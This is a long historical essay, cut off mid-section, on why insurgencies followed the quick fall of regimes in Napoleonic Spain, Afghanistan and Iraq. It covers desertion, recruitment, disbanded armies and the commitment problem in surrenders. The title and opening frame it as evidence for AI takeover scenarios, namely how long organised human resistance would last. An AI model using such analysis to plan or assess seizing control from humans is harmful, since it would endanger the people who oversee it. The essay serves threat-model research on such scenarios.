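# Why insurgency followed the swift defeat of regimes in Spain, Afghanistan and Iraq, and what it implies for AI takeover

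## How fast the three regimes fell and how long the fighting lasted

In 1808 Napoleon took the crown of Spain from its royal family and gave it to his brother. In 2001 the United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban, an Islamist movement that then ruled most of Afghanistan, out of Kabul in just over five weeks. In 2003 a US-led coalition took Baghdad in under three weeks. In all three countries the old rulers lost power within weeks or months, and armed resistance then grew and lasted for years. This pattern bears on AI safety because some accounts of AI takeover (a scenario in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes) depend on how quickly organised human resistance would end.

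Regime change is when a foreign power removes a country's rulers and installs or sponsors others. An insurgency is an organised armed struggle against a government or occupier by fighters who avoid open battle and live among civilians. "Guerrilla" is Spanish for "little war", and in English it means a fighter in a small irregular band, or that way of fighting. English speakers took the word from the war against Napoleon, but the practice was older. *Guerrillas in Spain from the Peninsular to the Carlist War* mentions Dutch irregulars who had fought the Spanish Empire more than a century before. Decapitation is killing or capturing the leaders of a state or armed group to disable it. Regeneration is the recovery of armed resistance after heavy losses, through new recruits, weapons, leaders and organisation.

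### Spain, 1808–1814

Napoleon gained control of the Spanish throne in 1808 with barely any fighting by the Spanish army. French troops had entered Spain in October 1807 as allies on their way to Portugal, and in February and March 1808 they seized the main fortresses of the north, largely by trickery. On 19 March, after a riot, King Charles IV abdicated in favour of his son Ferdinand VII. Marshal Joachim Murat, Napoleon's brother-in-law, entered Madrid four days later. Napoleon summoned Charles and Ferdinand to Bayonne, just inside France, and in early May he made both give up their claims and gave the throne to his own brother Joseph.

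The people of Madrid rose on 2 May, when Murat's men came to take away Ferdinand's youngest brother. The British historian Oman (1902), in *A history of the Peninsular War, Vol. 1, 1807-1809*, says the fighting lasted no more than four hours and killed somewhat more than a thousand people, four-fifths of them Spaniards. About forty of the roughly 3,000 Spanish soldiers in the garrison joined in. Murat and Napoleon believed they had crushed the opposition, and for two or three weeks they had reason to. Most provincial governors seemed ready to obey Murat's orders, including one to send the Mediterranean squadron to Toulon.

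The provinces then rebelled without their officials. Asturias, a mountainous principality on the north coast, had one battalion of regulars and one of militia. It rose on 24 May, declared war on Napoleon the next day and ordered a levy of 18,000 men. Galicia, which already had 32 battalions, followed on 30 May. According to Oman, the insurrection came to centre on five places, each with a junta (a local governing committee) that raised its own army. In July a Spanish army forced a French corps to surrender at Bailén, in Andalusia. Joseph left Madrid less than two weeks after entering it, and the French fell back behind the river Ebro in the north-east.

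Napoleon came in person that autumn with some 300,000 troops, according to *Napoleon's Nightmare*, a thesis by a Spanish marine officer (de la Pisa, 2011). This campaign is the part of the war that most resembles a swift conquest. History of War's *Siege of Madrid, 1-4 December 1808* dates the first French victory, at Zornoza, to 31 October. The French won again at Gamonal and Espinosa on 10 November, at Tudela on 23 November and at the Somosierra pass on 30 November, and Madrid surrendered on 4 December. But much of the losing side escaped. Several thousand of Madrid's defenders left before the French entered. The army that had lost at Tudela regrouped at Cuenca, in dreadful condition and without its guns. Seven or eight thousand men from two other broken divisions gathered at Talavera, where they murdered their general and, some days later, agreed to march under new ones. Oman doubts that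 French decrees had force anywhere in Spain outside Madrid and the other towns with French garrisons.

Spain's regular armies kept losing through 1810. De la Pisa argues that guerrillas filled the gap left by those defeats, so French commanders had to fight field armies while also guarding every road and supply column behind them. French strength in Spain peaked at about 325,000 men in January 1810. In June 1813 an allied army under the future Duke of Wellington routed Joseph's forces at Vitoria, and by the spring of 1814 the French were back across the Pyrenees and Ferdinand was king again.

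### Afghanistan, 2001–2021

The Taliban had sheltered al-Qaeda, the jihadist network that carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, and refused to hand over its leaders. US airstrikes began on 7 October, according to the chronology in *U.S. Military Withdrawal and Taliban Takeover in Afghanistan* (Thomas, 2021), compiled for the US Congress. Most of the troops on the ground were Afghans of the Northern Alliance, the Taliban's surviving domestic enemies, who advanced with small teams of American special forces and CIA officers. The Taliban had left Kabul by 13 November. Kandahar, where their movement began, fell in December, after Taliban leaders reportedly offered surrender terms that US officials rejected.

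Farrell (2018), in *Unbeatable*, counts 18,000 bombs dropped in the Afghan air campaign and cites an estimate of 8,000 to 12,000 Taliban dead. According to a US National Defense University Press history of the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the whole operation took under ten weeks and was successful but not decisive, because the leaders of the Taliban and al-Qaeda escaped with many of their senior men, mostly into Pakistan.

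There was little fighting in Afghanistan for two years after the Taliban regime fell, while about 15,000 foreign troops, two-thirds of them American, tried to steady a country of nearly 30 million people. US officials declared an end to major combat operations on 1 May 2003. Farrell established from interviews with Taliban leaders and commanders that small Taliban groups were by then already at work in five southern and eastern provinces. Senior figures had also set up a leadership council in the Pakistani city of Quetta. From 2004 the movement returned in a more concerted way. In Musa Qala, a district of Helmand province, it took every village within two or three months of arriving in force in 2005. Nationally, security incidents rose from about 100 a week in the worst weeks of 2004 to more than 900 a week in the worst weeks of 2009, according to the NDU Press history.

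Foreign troop numbers rose after the violence did, reaching about 140,000 in 2010. Thomas thinks this "surge" arguably weakened the Taliban's advance, but by 2010 the Obama administration had concluded that military means alone would not settle the war. In May 2016 the US command rated only 65 percent of the country's districts as under government control. In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw. The Congressional Research Service's *Taliban Establish Control Over Afghanistan Amid Government Collapse and U.S. Withdrawal* dates the Taliban's first capture of a provincial capital to 6 August 2021. Nine days later they entered Kabul, reportedly against little resistance. The government that the United States had built and paid for over nearly two decades lost its cities faster than the Taliban had lost theirs in 2001.

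### Iraq, 2003–2017

The coalition attacked Iraq on 20 March 2003 and took Baghdad on 9 April. *The US Invasion of Iraq*, a case study from Oxford University Press, describes an army that largely fell apart by itself, as many soldiers surrendered on meeting US forces or threw off their uniforms and fled. Members of the Fedayeen Saddam, an irregular militia loyal to the dictator Saddam Hussein, blended into the population and formed the core of the first guerrilla groups. In May, President George W. Bush declared major combat operations over.

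The trouble had already started in Fallujah, a conservative city west of Baghdad that the invasion had bypassed. American troops arrived in late April. *Learning from Iraq* (Metz, 2007) recounts that within days a rally turned into a protest against their presence, shooting killed at least 13 Iraqis, and attackers threw grenades into a US Army compound. Gunmen killed American soldiers in Baghdad in early May and at a checkpoint near Fallujah on 27 May. Over the summer the attacks spread and grew more skilful as former soldiers joined in, having lost their jobs when the occupiers disbanded the Iraqi army.

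American commanders were slow to accept that they faced a guerrilla war. Major General Raymond Odierno, who led one of the divisions in Iraq, said it was not guerrilla warfare "because it's not coordinated, it's not organized, and it's not led". General John Abizaid, the new commander of US forces in the region, described "a classical guerrilla type campaign" on 16 July, 98 days after Baghdad fell.

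Former members of the regime made up most of the early insurgency in Iraq. Jihadists, many of them foreign, became more prominent later, and by 2006 Sunni and Shia militias were attacking each other's civilians and mosques. Bush sent reinforcements in 2007, bringing the American force to a peak of about 170,000, and Sunni tribes that had begun to turn on the jihadists in 2005 now fought them in earnest. Violence dropped steeply. US combat deaths fell from 85 in August 2005 to seven in August 2009, according to Oxford University Press. US troops left in December 2011. Two and a half years later Islamic State, a successor to al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, captured the northern city of Mosul and much of the surrounding country. The Iraqi government declared victory over it in December 2017.

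### The three wars side by side

| | Spain | Afghanistan | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to the fall of the capital | None in March 1808, when the French entered Madrid as allies; 34 in the winter campaign (31 October to 4 December 1808) | 37 (7 October to 13 November 2001) | 20 (20 March to 9 April 2003) |
| What happened to the ruler | Ferdinand VII gave up the crown under pressure and stayed a captive in France until 1814 | Mullah Omar escaped; US forces never caught him | Saddam Hussein hid until US troops caught him in December 2003; the new Iraqi government executed him in 2006 |
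| Gap before sustained resistance | About three weeks from the Madrid rising to the provincial risings | About a year to the first small groups; more than two years to a return in force | Two to three months |
| Duration | Six years (May 1808 to April 1814) | Nearly 20 years (October 2001 to August 2021) | Almost nine years to the US withdrawal (March 2003 to December 2011); war with Islamic State until December 2017 |
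| Peak occupying force | About 325,000 (January 1810) | About 140,000 (2010) | About 170,000 US troops (2007) |
| Outcome | Allied armies drove the French out; the old dynasty returned | The Taliban regained power | The old regime never returned; the government set up under the occupation survived |

The gap before sustained resistance varies more than anything else in the table, from three weeks to more than two years. An observer of Afghanistan in spring 2003 would have had good reason to think the war was over. A quiet year after a conquest is therefore weak evidence that resistance has ended, especially where the defeated side has somewhere to wait.

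The outcomes differ just as much. Afghanistan's ousted regime was the only one to fight its way back to power. Spain recovered its king with the help of a large foreign army, and Iraq's insurgents inflicted years of losses on the occupier but never restored the government it had removed. The evidence that resistance can last is much stronger than the evidence that it can succeed.

### Where "swift destruction" fits badly

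None of the three wars quite fits the pattern in which an army and its leadership are swiftly destroyed and an unexpected insurgency follows.

Of the three cases, Spain least fits the pattern of swift defeat followed by insurgency. Napoleon seized the Spanish royal family by fraud while the army was still intact, and much of that army was in outlying provinces that the French did not hold. Oman points out that Napoleon's plan to move Spanish troops away from Madrid had made those provinces unusually strong. The rising began before the main defeats of the Spanish armies, and the juntas raised new armies after each defeat. As a result, regular forces fought alongside the guerrillas, though badly, for most of the war.

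In Afghanistan the army did break, and the Taliban lost the state and many fighters. But their leadership survived almost intact, so they still had people who knew how to build a movement. Mullah Omar was out of reach by early 2002, and his deputy ran the Quetta council from 2003.

Iraq comes closest, since its army did dissolve within three weeks, but most of its soldiers were alive and at home. Saddam's sons Uday and Qusay remained at large until US forces killed them in July 2003. Saddam himself stayed free for eight months after Baghdad fell, the whole period in which the insurgency took shape. Many observers hoped that his capture would demoralize the insurgents, but according to Oxford University Press, the insurgency got worse in 2004 and 2005. His remaining free therefore cannot have kept the insurgency going, although it may have helped it start.

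The three wars are good evidence that taking a capital and removing a government leaves much of a country's capacity to fight in place. No invader in these wars destroyed the army and caught the leaders in the first weeks, so we can learn little from them about what would follow if one did.

The three cases were also selected because resistance followed. In *Spain's Invisible Army*, Hennessy treats Spain as the dramatic exception among Napoleon's many European conquests. Elsewhere, in this account, elites and populations broadly accepted French rule and sometimes welcomed it, and the revolts of 1805 to 1812 in places such as Naples and the Tyrol stayed mostly local.

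## Where the fighters and weapons came from

Officers, pay, food and orders hold an army together. A lost battle usually breaks the army up but leaves most of its men alive. They know how to shoot, and many still have their muskets. Whether the victor faces an insurgency depends on what these men do next and who joins them.

### Blake's army after María and Belchite

In June 1809 the Spanish general Joaquín Blake marched on Saragossa, the capital of Aragon, with about 20,000 men. The French general Louis-Gabriel Suchet beat him at María on 15 June, when Blake had only half his force at hand, and again at Belchite three days later. At Belchite a shell blew up an ammunition wagon behind the Spanish guns, soldiers along the line cried treason, and the whole army fled through the town towards the bridge beyond it.

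According to History of War's *Rout of Belchite, 18 June 1809*, Blake lost 4,000 to 5,000 men at María. He had only 12,000 left when he reached Belchite, so another 3,000 to 4,000 had dropped out on the road. The second battle was short and killed few men, but some 2,000 more disappeared in the retreat that followed, and by the end of the month he had fewer than 10,000. By these figures, roughly 5,000 to 6,000 men slipped away from the army in two weeks, at least as many as the French killed, wounded or captured at María.

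Suchet writes in his memoirs, *War in Spain*, that after Blake's defeat some of Blake's soldiers went home and others scattered through the country, where they brought experienced officers and trained soldiers to existing guerrilla bands. New bands appeared in the mountains around Calatayud, Huesca and Barbastro. Suchet thought the insurrection then became far more dangerous to the French than Blake's army had been, though generals writing their memoirs have reason to make their opponents seem formidable. *Conqueror and Administrator* (Rollet, 2008), a thesis by a French officer, also describes escaped regulars regrouping under their old officers and civilians joining them, but it relies heavily on Suchet, so it is not much of an independent check.

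Some bands had origins outside Blake's defeated army. Villacampa, who held out in Aragon for nearly the whole war, built his corps around two regular regiments, about 3,000 men in all, from the Marquis of La Romana's army. The French captured Renovales, another officer, at the siege of Saragossa. He broke his parole by escaping at Pamplona on the way to France, and went on to command the valleys west of Jaca. According to Suchet, the people of the upper valleys had received money and arms before Blake's campaign failed, because their rising was meant to help his advance.

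Peasants, landowners, priests and monks joined these soldiers in bands, often led by former smugglers who knew the back roads. Others were forced to join. The bands also made young men re-enlist in the regular armies.

Two French operations that summer show that taking a position did not always remove the men in it. In July Suchet tried to surround the fortified convent of Nuestra Señora del Águila before daybreak, but the band there, under Colonel Ramón Gayán, escaped before the ring closed. The French destroyed a camp built for 3,000 men, along with its provisions, but caught almost nobody. The insurgents gathered again at Tremedal, a mountain church that Villacampa had fortified, according to Suchet. In August the French stormed another convent, San Juan de la Peña, from three sides and killed or captured the whole garrison. Such attacks reduce the number of fighters only when the defenders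 stay and fight.

### Pay, plunder and muskets

The Junta Suprema, the committee that governed unoccupied Spain in King Ferdinand's name, began licensing irregular bands six months before Belchite. Its decree of 28 December 1808, the *Reglamento*, provided for *partidas* of about 50 horsemen and as many men on foot, who could ride behind the horsemen when necessary, and for *cuadrillas*, bands of former smugglers. Smugglers who came forward within eight days received a pardon, and the treasury would buy their unsold contraband.

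The terms resembled a commercial offer. A mounted man earned ten reales a day and a man on foot six. The men bought their own food from this pay, while the state supplied arms and ammunition. They kept any money, jewellery and clothing they took from the enemy and divided it in proportion to their pay. The treasury bought captured weapons, horses, food and carts, paying 600 reales for a cavalry horse with its arms and harness. The preamble openly refers to letting brave men enrich themselves honourably with enemy booty.

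One article of the decree barred the bands from taking men who had already enlisted or been drafted, because the Junta wanted the bands to add to the army, not drain it. The rule excluded many of the men who were taking to the hills after lost battles, but Rollet says the government never managed to enforce the decree.

Later orders loosened the terms. On 28 February 1809 the Junta Suprema extended a measure from Valencia to the whole kingdom. Any private person who took arms, horses, food, valuables or money from the French owned them outright, and the treasury kept only first refusal on cannon, arms and horses. In April came an instruction for the *Corso Terrestre*, or privateering on land, which let bands keep captured money, supplies and equipment as a licensed privateer would at sea. Rollet reads this as the government backing down and letting the bands operate by themselves. Carrasco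 Alvarez (1996), in *Colaboración y conflicto en la España antinapoleónica (1808-1814)*, dates the instruction to 17 April and suspects that bands mostly ignored such rules, since villages kept complaining and the authorities kept issuing new rules. Provincial juntas also raised bands themselves. Carrasco Alvarez cites a letter of May 1809 congratulating the junta of Extremadura because two of its members had raised more than 1,600 men.

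Weapons were scarcer than volunteers. That same winter, the Junta Suprema issued rules for defending towns, which required local magistrates to list every firearm by calibre and have pikes made for people who had none. Householders were to keep stones, bricks, boiling water and quicklime on the upper floors. The Junta offered 60 reales for each musket taken from the French. Britain shipped hundreds of thousands of muskets, but mainly for the regular armies, so for many bands the nearest source of weapons was French convoys and stragglers.

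A list from 1812 records 38,520 men in 22 bands. The bands averaged about 1,750 men, many times the size the Junta had imagined in 1808. The total is still less than an eighth of the French force in Spain at its peak two years earlier. It is only a rough figure, since nobody could keep track of men who fought for a week and went back to the harvest.

### The dispute over motive

According to Spanish tradition, the guerrillas were patriots, and de la Pisa largely agrees. He lists religious feeling and the desire for independence as their main motives, followed closely by revenge for French atrocities, though he also mentions men who joined to avoid serving in the French baggage train.

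The British historian Charles Esdaile has spent much of his career attacking this picture. Lafon (2008), in *Charles J. Esdaile, Fighting Napoleon. Guerrillas, Bandits and Adventurers in Spain 1808-1814*, reviews his main book on the subject and sets out his case. Enthusiasm was real in 1808 but did not last. When conscription began to fall on all classes alike, the better-off evaded it by fraud on a large scale, and desertion spread even in Catalonia, a centre of the revolt. Some men joined guerrilla bands to escape army discipline or the law, but Esdaile ranks plunder above the other motives. Passing bands also forced many peasants to join. In Esdaile's account, even monks joined less out of faith than because their monasteries had been closed and they saw a chance for adventure.

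In *The Fatal Knot*, Tone (2005) uses the archives of Navarre to reach a different view. Tone argues that the guerrillas there were landowning peasants, rather than bandits or selfless patriots, and that they had a favourable position under the old regime and the means to defend it.

Esdaile and Tone disagree partly because Esdaile writes about Spain as a whole and Tone about a northern province where many peasants owned land. French rule threatened the farms and old provincial privileges of these peasants, while a landless labourer in another province might face imminent conscription. Either could end up in a guerrilla band. The decrees support Esdaile up to a point, because the Junta clearly expected money and pardons to attract recruits, but they cannot show why the recruits actually came. Lafon finds Esdaile's argument almost always well founded but regrets his neglect of French sources,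 and Esdaile concedes that the surviving documents allow contradictory readings.

The harder disagreement is over why men stayed in the bands. Their behaviour late in the war is better evidence than anyone's stated reasons. Esdaile observes that most bands showed little zeal in 1813, when the French were retreating and patriots would have fought hardest. He also grants that Francisco Espoz y Mina, who commanded the guerrillas of Navarre, gave Wellington crucial help that year. This evidence roughly fits Tone's account of Navarre and Esdaile's account of much of the rest of Spain.

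An occupier may be able to draw away draft evaders and plunderers with a pardon or better pay, but a landowner defending his standing wants guarantees about how the country will be governed. The French in Spain faced both kinds of recruit, as well as men who had joined after French troops killed their relatives.

### Iraq's dismissed soldiers

Blake's men left their army by running away. In Iraq the soldiers went home first, and the occupier then abolished the army they had left. On 23 May 2003 L. Paul Bremer, the American head of the Coalition Provisional Authority, which governed the country, signed Order Number 2. It dissolved the army, navy, air force, Republican Guard, intelligence services and Defence Ministry, together with militias such as the Fedayeen Saddam. It released all conscripts and promised other staff a termination payment. Officers of the rank of colonel and above counted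 as senior members of Saddam's Baath Party unless they could show otherwise, and so lost their pensions. (A separate order a week earlier had removed senior party members from public jobs.)

The order dismissed about 385,000 members of the armed forces, by the usual estimate. Some figures exceed 700,000, but these include the Interior Ministry, whose ordinary police kept their jobs.

Bremer and his defence adviser, Walter Slocombe, have always answered that there was no army left to disband. By mid-April no unit was intact, and looters had stripped the barracks, even of their plumbing. Most of the rank and file were Shia conscripts whom Sunni officers had treated badly, and they were unlikely to return if asked. Recalling the old army would also have alarmed the Kurds and many Shia, who remembered what it had done to them. The Authority planned to build a new force and began recruiting that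 summer.

This is accurate as a description of April 2003, but critics reply that an army that has gone home can still be called back, especially if it is owed wages. In March, President Bush had approved a plan to keep much of the regular army and use it for reconstruction. In May, Colonel Paul Hughes, an American officer in Baghdad, was in talks with former Iraqi commanders and reported that tens of thousands of soldiers wanted to register for emergency pay. The order ended those talks and publicly put men who had been waiting for instructions out of work. In June, after protests in which American troops shot two demonstrators dead, the Authority agreed to pay stipends to most of the career soldiers.

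The critics have the stronger case, though they sometimes overstate it. The first attacks around Fallujah came before the order, so it did not start the insurgency. Most former soldiers never fought the Americans, but the insurgents needed only a small share of them. Five percent of 385,000 is about 19,000 men, close to the highest figure American officials were giving for the whole insurgency in late 2004.

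### Unguarded depots and the question of a plan

American estimates of Iraq's munitions ranged from about 650,000 tons to more than a million, stored at thousands of sites. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in 2007 that the coalition had left many of these sites open to looters because commanders had too few troops to guard them and planners had assumed that Iraqi units would surrender intact and help to keep order. The agency linked looted explosives to the roadside bombs that caused about half of American combat casualties. The best-known loss was some 340 tonnes of high explosive from the Al Qaqaa complex, although people still dispute whether it disappeared before or after American troops first passed through.

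So many weapons were in private hands so soon that some American officials suspected Saddam had planned a guerrilla war. The two main official inquiries appear to disagree. Charles Duelfer, who led the search for Iraq's banned weapons, reported in 2004 that between August 2002 and January 2003 the regime had ordered commanders to hide weapons and equipment away from their bases, in some cases on farms and in private homes. Saddam also told his interrogators that he had expected the war to turn into an insurgency. The Iraqi Perspectives Project, a US military study of captured documents and interviews with captured officials, found no national plan for guerrilla war after a defeat, and no sign that the regime tried to improvise one as it collapsed.

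The findings are compatible. Governments that expect air attack disperse their weapons, and Saddam had reasons other than planning an insurgency to arm loyal irregulars across the country, chiefly his fear of another uprising like the one in 1991. His claim in custody that he had foreseen an insurgency is weak evidence, because the insurgency was already under way and he had good reason to take credit for it. The regime most likely scattered weapons and trained irregulars for other purposes, and both were available when local groups began to organise. The Iraqi case therefore gives little support to the idea that an insurgency requires the defeated state to have prepared it in advance.

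The Americans had no plan either. *Insurgency and Counterinsurgency in Iraq* (Hoffman, 2006) quotes a senior officer who could not judge the quality of post-war planning "because I never really saw any". Hoffman concludes that nobody seems even to have considered that organised resistance might grow into an insurgency. He also cites a RAND study of British campaigns in the 1950s, which found that recognising an insurgency late was damaging because insurgents gain a foothold before they meet any organised opposition. In the first months they can recruit while losing few fighters.

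### The Taliban who went home

Farrell cites an estimate of 8,000 to 12,000 Taliban dead in 2001. Relative to the size of the force, this is the heaviest toll of the initial campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq. Nobody counted the bodies or knew exactly how many men the Taliban had, though outside estimates were mostly around 50,000. If both estimates are right, 16 to 24 percent of the force died and 38,000 to 42,000 men survived.

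Several thousand of the survivors became prisoners, and an unknown number were wounded. Some crossed into Pakistan. Many of the rest went back to their villages, often after local commanders had changed sides or negotiated a surrender. The country had been at war since 1978, so few of them needed anyone to arm them. The movement could call on these men when it returned in force.

### The replacement arithmetic

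Simple bookkeeping shows how a force can take losses like these and still grow. The number of fighters next month equals the number now, plus recruits, minus those killed, captured and quitting:

*F*(next month) = *F*(now) + *R* − *K* − *C* − *Q*

The force shrinks only when *K* + *C* + *Q* is larger than *R*. This is true by definition, but it is useful for calculating how many recruits a set of published figures implies.

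The terms also differ in how permanent they are. The dead cannot return to the war, but a prisoner may escape, as Renovales did, or be released. A man who quits can be recruited again, with training he lacked the first time. Almost all of the fall in Taliban strength that was not due to deaths was reversible in these ways.

Iraq in 2004 is the best case for this calculation because American and Iraqi officials estimated most of the figures it needs. In November 2003 General Abizaid, the regional commander, said that active fighters did not exceed 5,000. By October 2004 American officials estimated a hard core of 8,000 to 12,000, or about 20,000 including active supporters. In January 2005 the head of Iraqi intelligence, Mohammed Shahwani, put the hard core at 40,000. That month General George Casey, who commanded the coalition forces, said his troops had killed or captured about 15,000 insurgents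 over the past year.

Casey's figure almost certainly includes many people who were not insurgents. The Red Cross reported in February 2004 that some coalition intelligence officers thought 70 to 90 percent of detainees had been arrested by mistake. The table therefore shows the calculation twice, once with all 15,000 as fighters and once with only a fifth. Both versions start from Abizaid's 5,000 and assume that nobody quit and no captured fighter returned.

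| Fighters at the end of 2004 | Recruits needed in the year if all 15,000 losses were fighters | Recruits needed if 3,000 were |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 18,000 (1,500 a month) | 6,000 (500 a month) |
| 12,000 | 22,000 (about 1,800 a month) | 10,000 (about 800 a month) |
| 20,000 | 30,000 (2,500 a month) | 18,000 (1,500 a month) |
| 40,000 | 50,000 (about 4,200 a month) | 38,000 (about 3,200 a month) |

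The estimates differ by a factor of eight, so none is reliable enough to quote as the Iraqi insurgency's recruitment rate. But in all of them, the insurgents recruited more men in a year than they had at the start. If any insurgents quit, the estimates would be higher still.

The main weakness of this calculation is the starting figure. If Abizaid had missed two-thirds of the insurgents and there were really 15,000 in late 2003, the lowest combinations in the table would require no recruits. That is unlikely, because attacks rose steeply during 2004, but it is possible. Part-time fighters also make the number hard to define, because a man who plants one bomb for money and then goes back to work counts as an insurgent one day but not the next.

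These flows are tiny beside the population that supplied them. Iraq had about 25 million people, so 1,000 recruits a month meant one person in 25,000. An occupier could win over or frighten off nearly everyone and still face that many. It can reduce the number of fighters by killing and capturing them faster than new ones join, provided the violence does not itself produce recruits. The occupier in Iraq could also influence the equation's other two terms, *R* and *Q*, in May 2003, when several hundred thousand trained men were at home waiting to hear whether they would be paid.

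## Why surrender did not hold

A defeated soldier who goes home has stopped fighting, but he and the victor have not agreed to anything. The lull becomes peace only if someone on the losing side has the authority to surrender, someone on the winning side is willing to accept, and the losers believe the victor will keep the terms once they have given up their weapons. In Spain the royal family signed terms, but most of the country did not feel bound by them. In Iraq nobody signed any. In Afghanistan senior Taliban offered to surrender, but the deal broke down over what would happen to them afterwards.

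### The commitment problem

War harms both sides, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to more fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders so often fail to reach one. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and the other side knows this. Fearon was writing about states, which have no authority above them to enforce a bargain.

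The problem is worse in civil wars. According to *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997), 55 percent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, but only 20 percent of civil wars did. The enemies held formal negotiations in 17 of the 41 civil wars studied, and nearly all of those talks produced at least a draft ceasefire. The main obstacle was disarmament. Two states that make peace keep their armies and their border, while the parties to a civil war must end up with one army between them. The weaker side therefore eventually has to give up its only means of punishing a breach, even if it disarms in stages.

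Walter found that talks succeeded whenever an outside power agreed to enforce the terms and usually failed when none did. To be credible, a guarantor must have its own interest in the outcome, have enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and show visibly that it will act, for example by stationing troops where the fighters assemble. Guarantors may achieve less than this finding suggests, since outside powers may prefer to back settlements that already look promising.

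A simple example shows how the problem looks to one man. Suppose a former commander values a safe life at home at 10, arrest or death at −20, and going back to war, with all its dangers, at −5. These numbers are illustrative. If *p* is the chance, as he sees it, that the authorities will leave him alone, then submitting is worth

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20

He submits only if this is more than −5, so *p* must be above 0.5. At *p* = 0.8, submitting is worth 4, and he stays at home. If the police then start arresting men like him and he lowers his estimate to 0.4, submitting is worth −8, and he does better to fight. He can switch from submitting to fighting without changing his beliefs about God, the government or the foreigners.

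The threshold depends on the other values. If the worst he expects is a short and decent imprisonment, which he counts as −8, he will submit if *p* is above one in six. If he has a refuge across the border that raises the value of fighting to 0, he will submit only if *p* is above two-thirds. If he counts death as −300, even a 95 percent chance of safety is not quite enough, which fits Walter's observation that groups often reject disarmament plans that carry only a slight risk of attack. A man who values fighting at more than 10, for instance because he thinks it a religious duty, will fight however safe his home is. Much of the dispute about Afghanistan is over how many such men there were in 2002.

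The victor's promise is hard to believe because once the commander has disarmed, arresting him carries little risk and may bring a reward.

### Abdications signed in captivity

The documents that transferred the Spanish crown to Napoleon were formally in order. Charles IV ceded his rights on 5 May 1808. Ferdinand returned the crown to his father the next day and gave up his rights as heir on 10 May. Later, while confined in France, Ferdinand wrote to congratulate Joseph on his accession.

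Part of the Spanish elite accepted this. Napoleon summoned 150 notables to Bayonne to approve a constitution, and 91 signed it in July. Joseph formed his first government largely from men who had served the Bourbons, including Ferdinand's own war minister, Gonzalo O'Farrill. Some thought resistance would only ruin the country. Others hoped a Bonaparte would carry out reforms that the old dynasty had blocked. But many officials obeyed only while French troops were nearby. The Council of Castile, the kingdom's highest court, went along with the change of dynasty in May but declared the abdications void on 11 August, after the defeat at Bailén had driven Joseph out of Madrid.

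Opponents of the transfer argued that father and son had signed under duress, on French soil and in Napoleon's power, and that a king could not give his kingdom away even willingly. The Cortes, the parliament that met near Cádiz in 1810, adopted both objections in its first decree, but declared the cession void chiefly because the nation had not consented. On 1 January 1811 it also refused in advance to recognise any agreement the king might make while he was a captive.

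In December 1813 Napoleon needed peace in Spain. In the Treaty of Valençay he recognised Ferdinand, his captive, as king, and Ferdinand agreed to end the war. The Spanish government refused to ratify the treaty, citing the decree of 1811, so Ferdinand could not deliver the peace he had promised.

Ferdinand might have secured more compliance if he had been free. When he left Madrid in April 1808, he told his subjects to treat the French as friends, and most of them did so until Napoleon deposed him. He had even asked for a Bonaparte bride. Fearon mentions the question of which prince sits on the Spanish throne as a possible example of an indivisible stake, though he does not find it wholly convincing. Powell (2006) argues that supposedly indivisible stakes are really commitment problems, and the events of 1808 fit this view. Ferdinand could conceivably have ruled as Napoleon's client king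 under a compromise, but Napoleon had just seized the fortresses of an ally, so few Spaniards had reason to trust him to keep any bargain.

Joseph's Spanish supporters faced the same problem after his defeat. Ferdinand had promised in the Treaty of Valençay to restore their offices and property, but once back in power in May 1814, he banished many of them. By the usual estimate, about 12,000 people had gone into exile in France.

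### Iraq's senior Baathists

No Iraqi authority surrendered on behalf of the country in 2003. Saddam Hussein was in hiding, and his ministers had scattered. The occupiers set the terms alone. On 16 May, Bremer signed the order that mattered most to the old regime's civilian officials, Coalition Provisional Authority Order Number 1 on the "de-Baathification of Iraqi society".

Members in the top four ranks of the Baath Party lost any public job they held and were banned from taking another. The ban also covered full members of any rank who worked in the top three layers of management in ministries, state companies, universities and hospitals. Bremer could make exceptions, but the rule otherwise went by position in the party, so a headmaster who had accepted party promotion to advance his career was banned along with a man who had informed on his neighbours.

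The Baath Party had perhaps two million members. Bremer expected his de-Baathification order to affect about 1 percent of them, or 20,000 people. The CIA's station chief in Baghdad reportedly warned him that it would drive 30,000 to 50,000 underground by nightfall, and some later estimates of the number dismissed reach 100,000. Thousands of those dismissed were teachers. Many ordinary members were Shia, but Sunni Arabs, about a fifth of the population, held a disproportionate share of the senior posts. A week later Bremer dissolved the army, whose officer corps was also heavily Sunni.

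People who had been dismissed could appeal, but from November 2003 their cases depended on old enemies. Bremer had handed enforcement to a commission under Ahmed Chalabi, a Shia exile who had spent years working for Saddam's overthrow. In April 2004 Bremer conceded that the policy had been badly applied and promised that many teachers could return. Parliament passed a somewhat milder law in 2008, but the restrictions persisted. Before the 2010 election the commission's successor barred about 500 candidates, including prominent Sunni politicians.

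Defenders of the order point out that Shia and Kurdish leaders wanted a purge, and that keeping Saddam's senior officials in place might have turned the majority of Iraqis against the occupation. The first attacks also came before the order. Nobody knows how many of the dismissed took up arms, but few of the schoolteachers and hospital managers among them seem likely to have done so. The order probably did more damage through its effect on people who never fought. It helped persuade Sunni Arabs that they had no place in the new state, so they had less reason to report the fighters in their towns. In the January 2005 election, only about 2 percent of voters turned out in Anbar, the mainly Sunni province west of Baghdad, although a boycott and insurgent threats explain much of that. Sunni tribes later changed sides, partly in return for American pay and protection.

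### The letter of 5 December 2001

The Taliban were the only defeated side in these wars whose leaders jointly offered to surrender while still free. By early December 2001 they held only Kandahar and two neighbouring provinces. A conference of Afghan factions at Bonn had just chosen Hamid Karzai as interim leader, and he was approaching Kandahar from the north. On 5 December a delegation led by the Taliban's defence minister, Mullah Obaidullah, brought him a letter.

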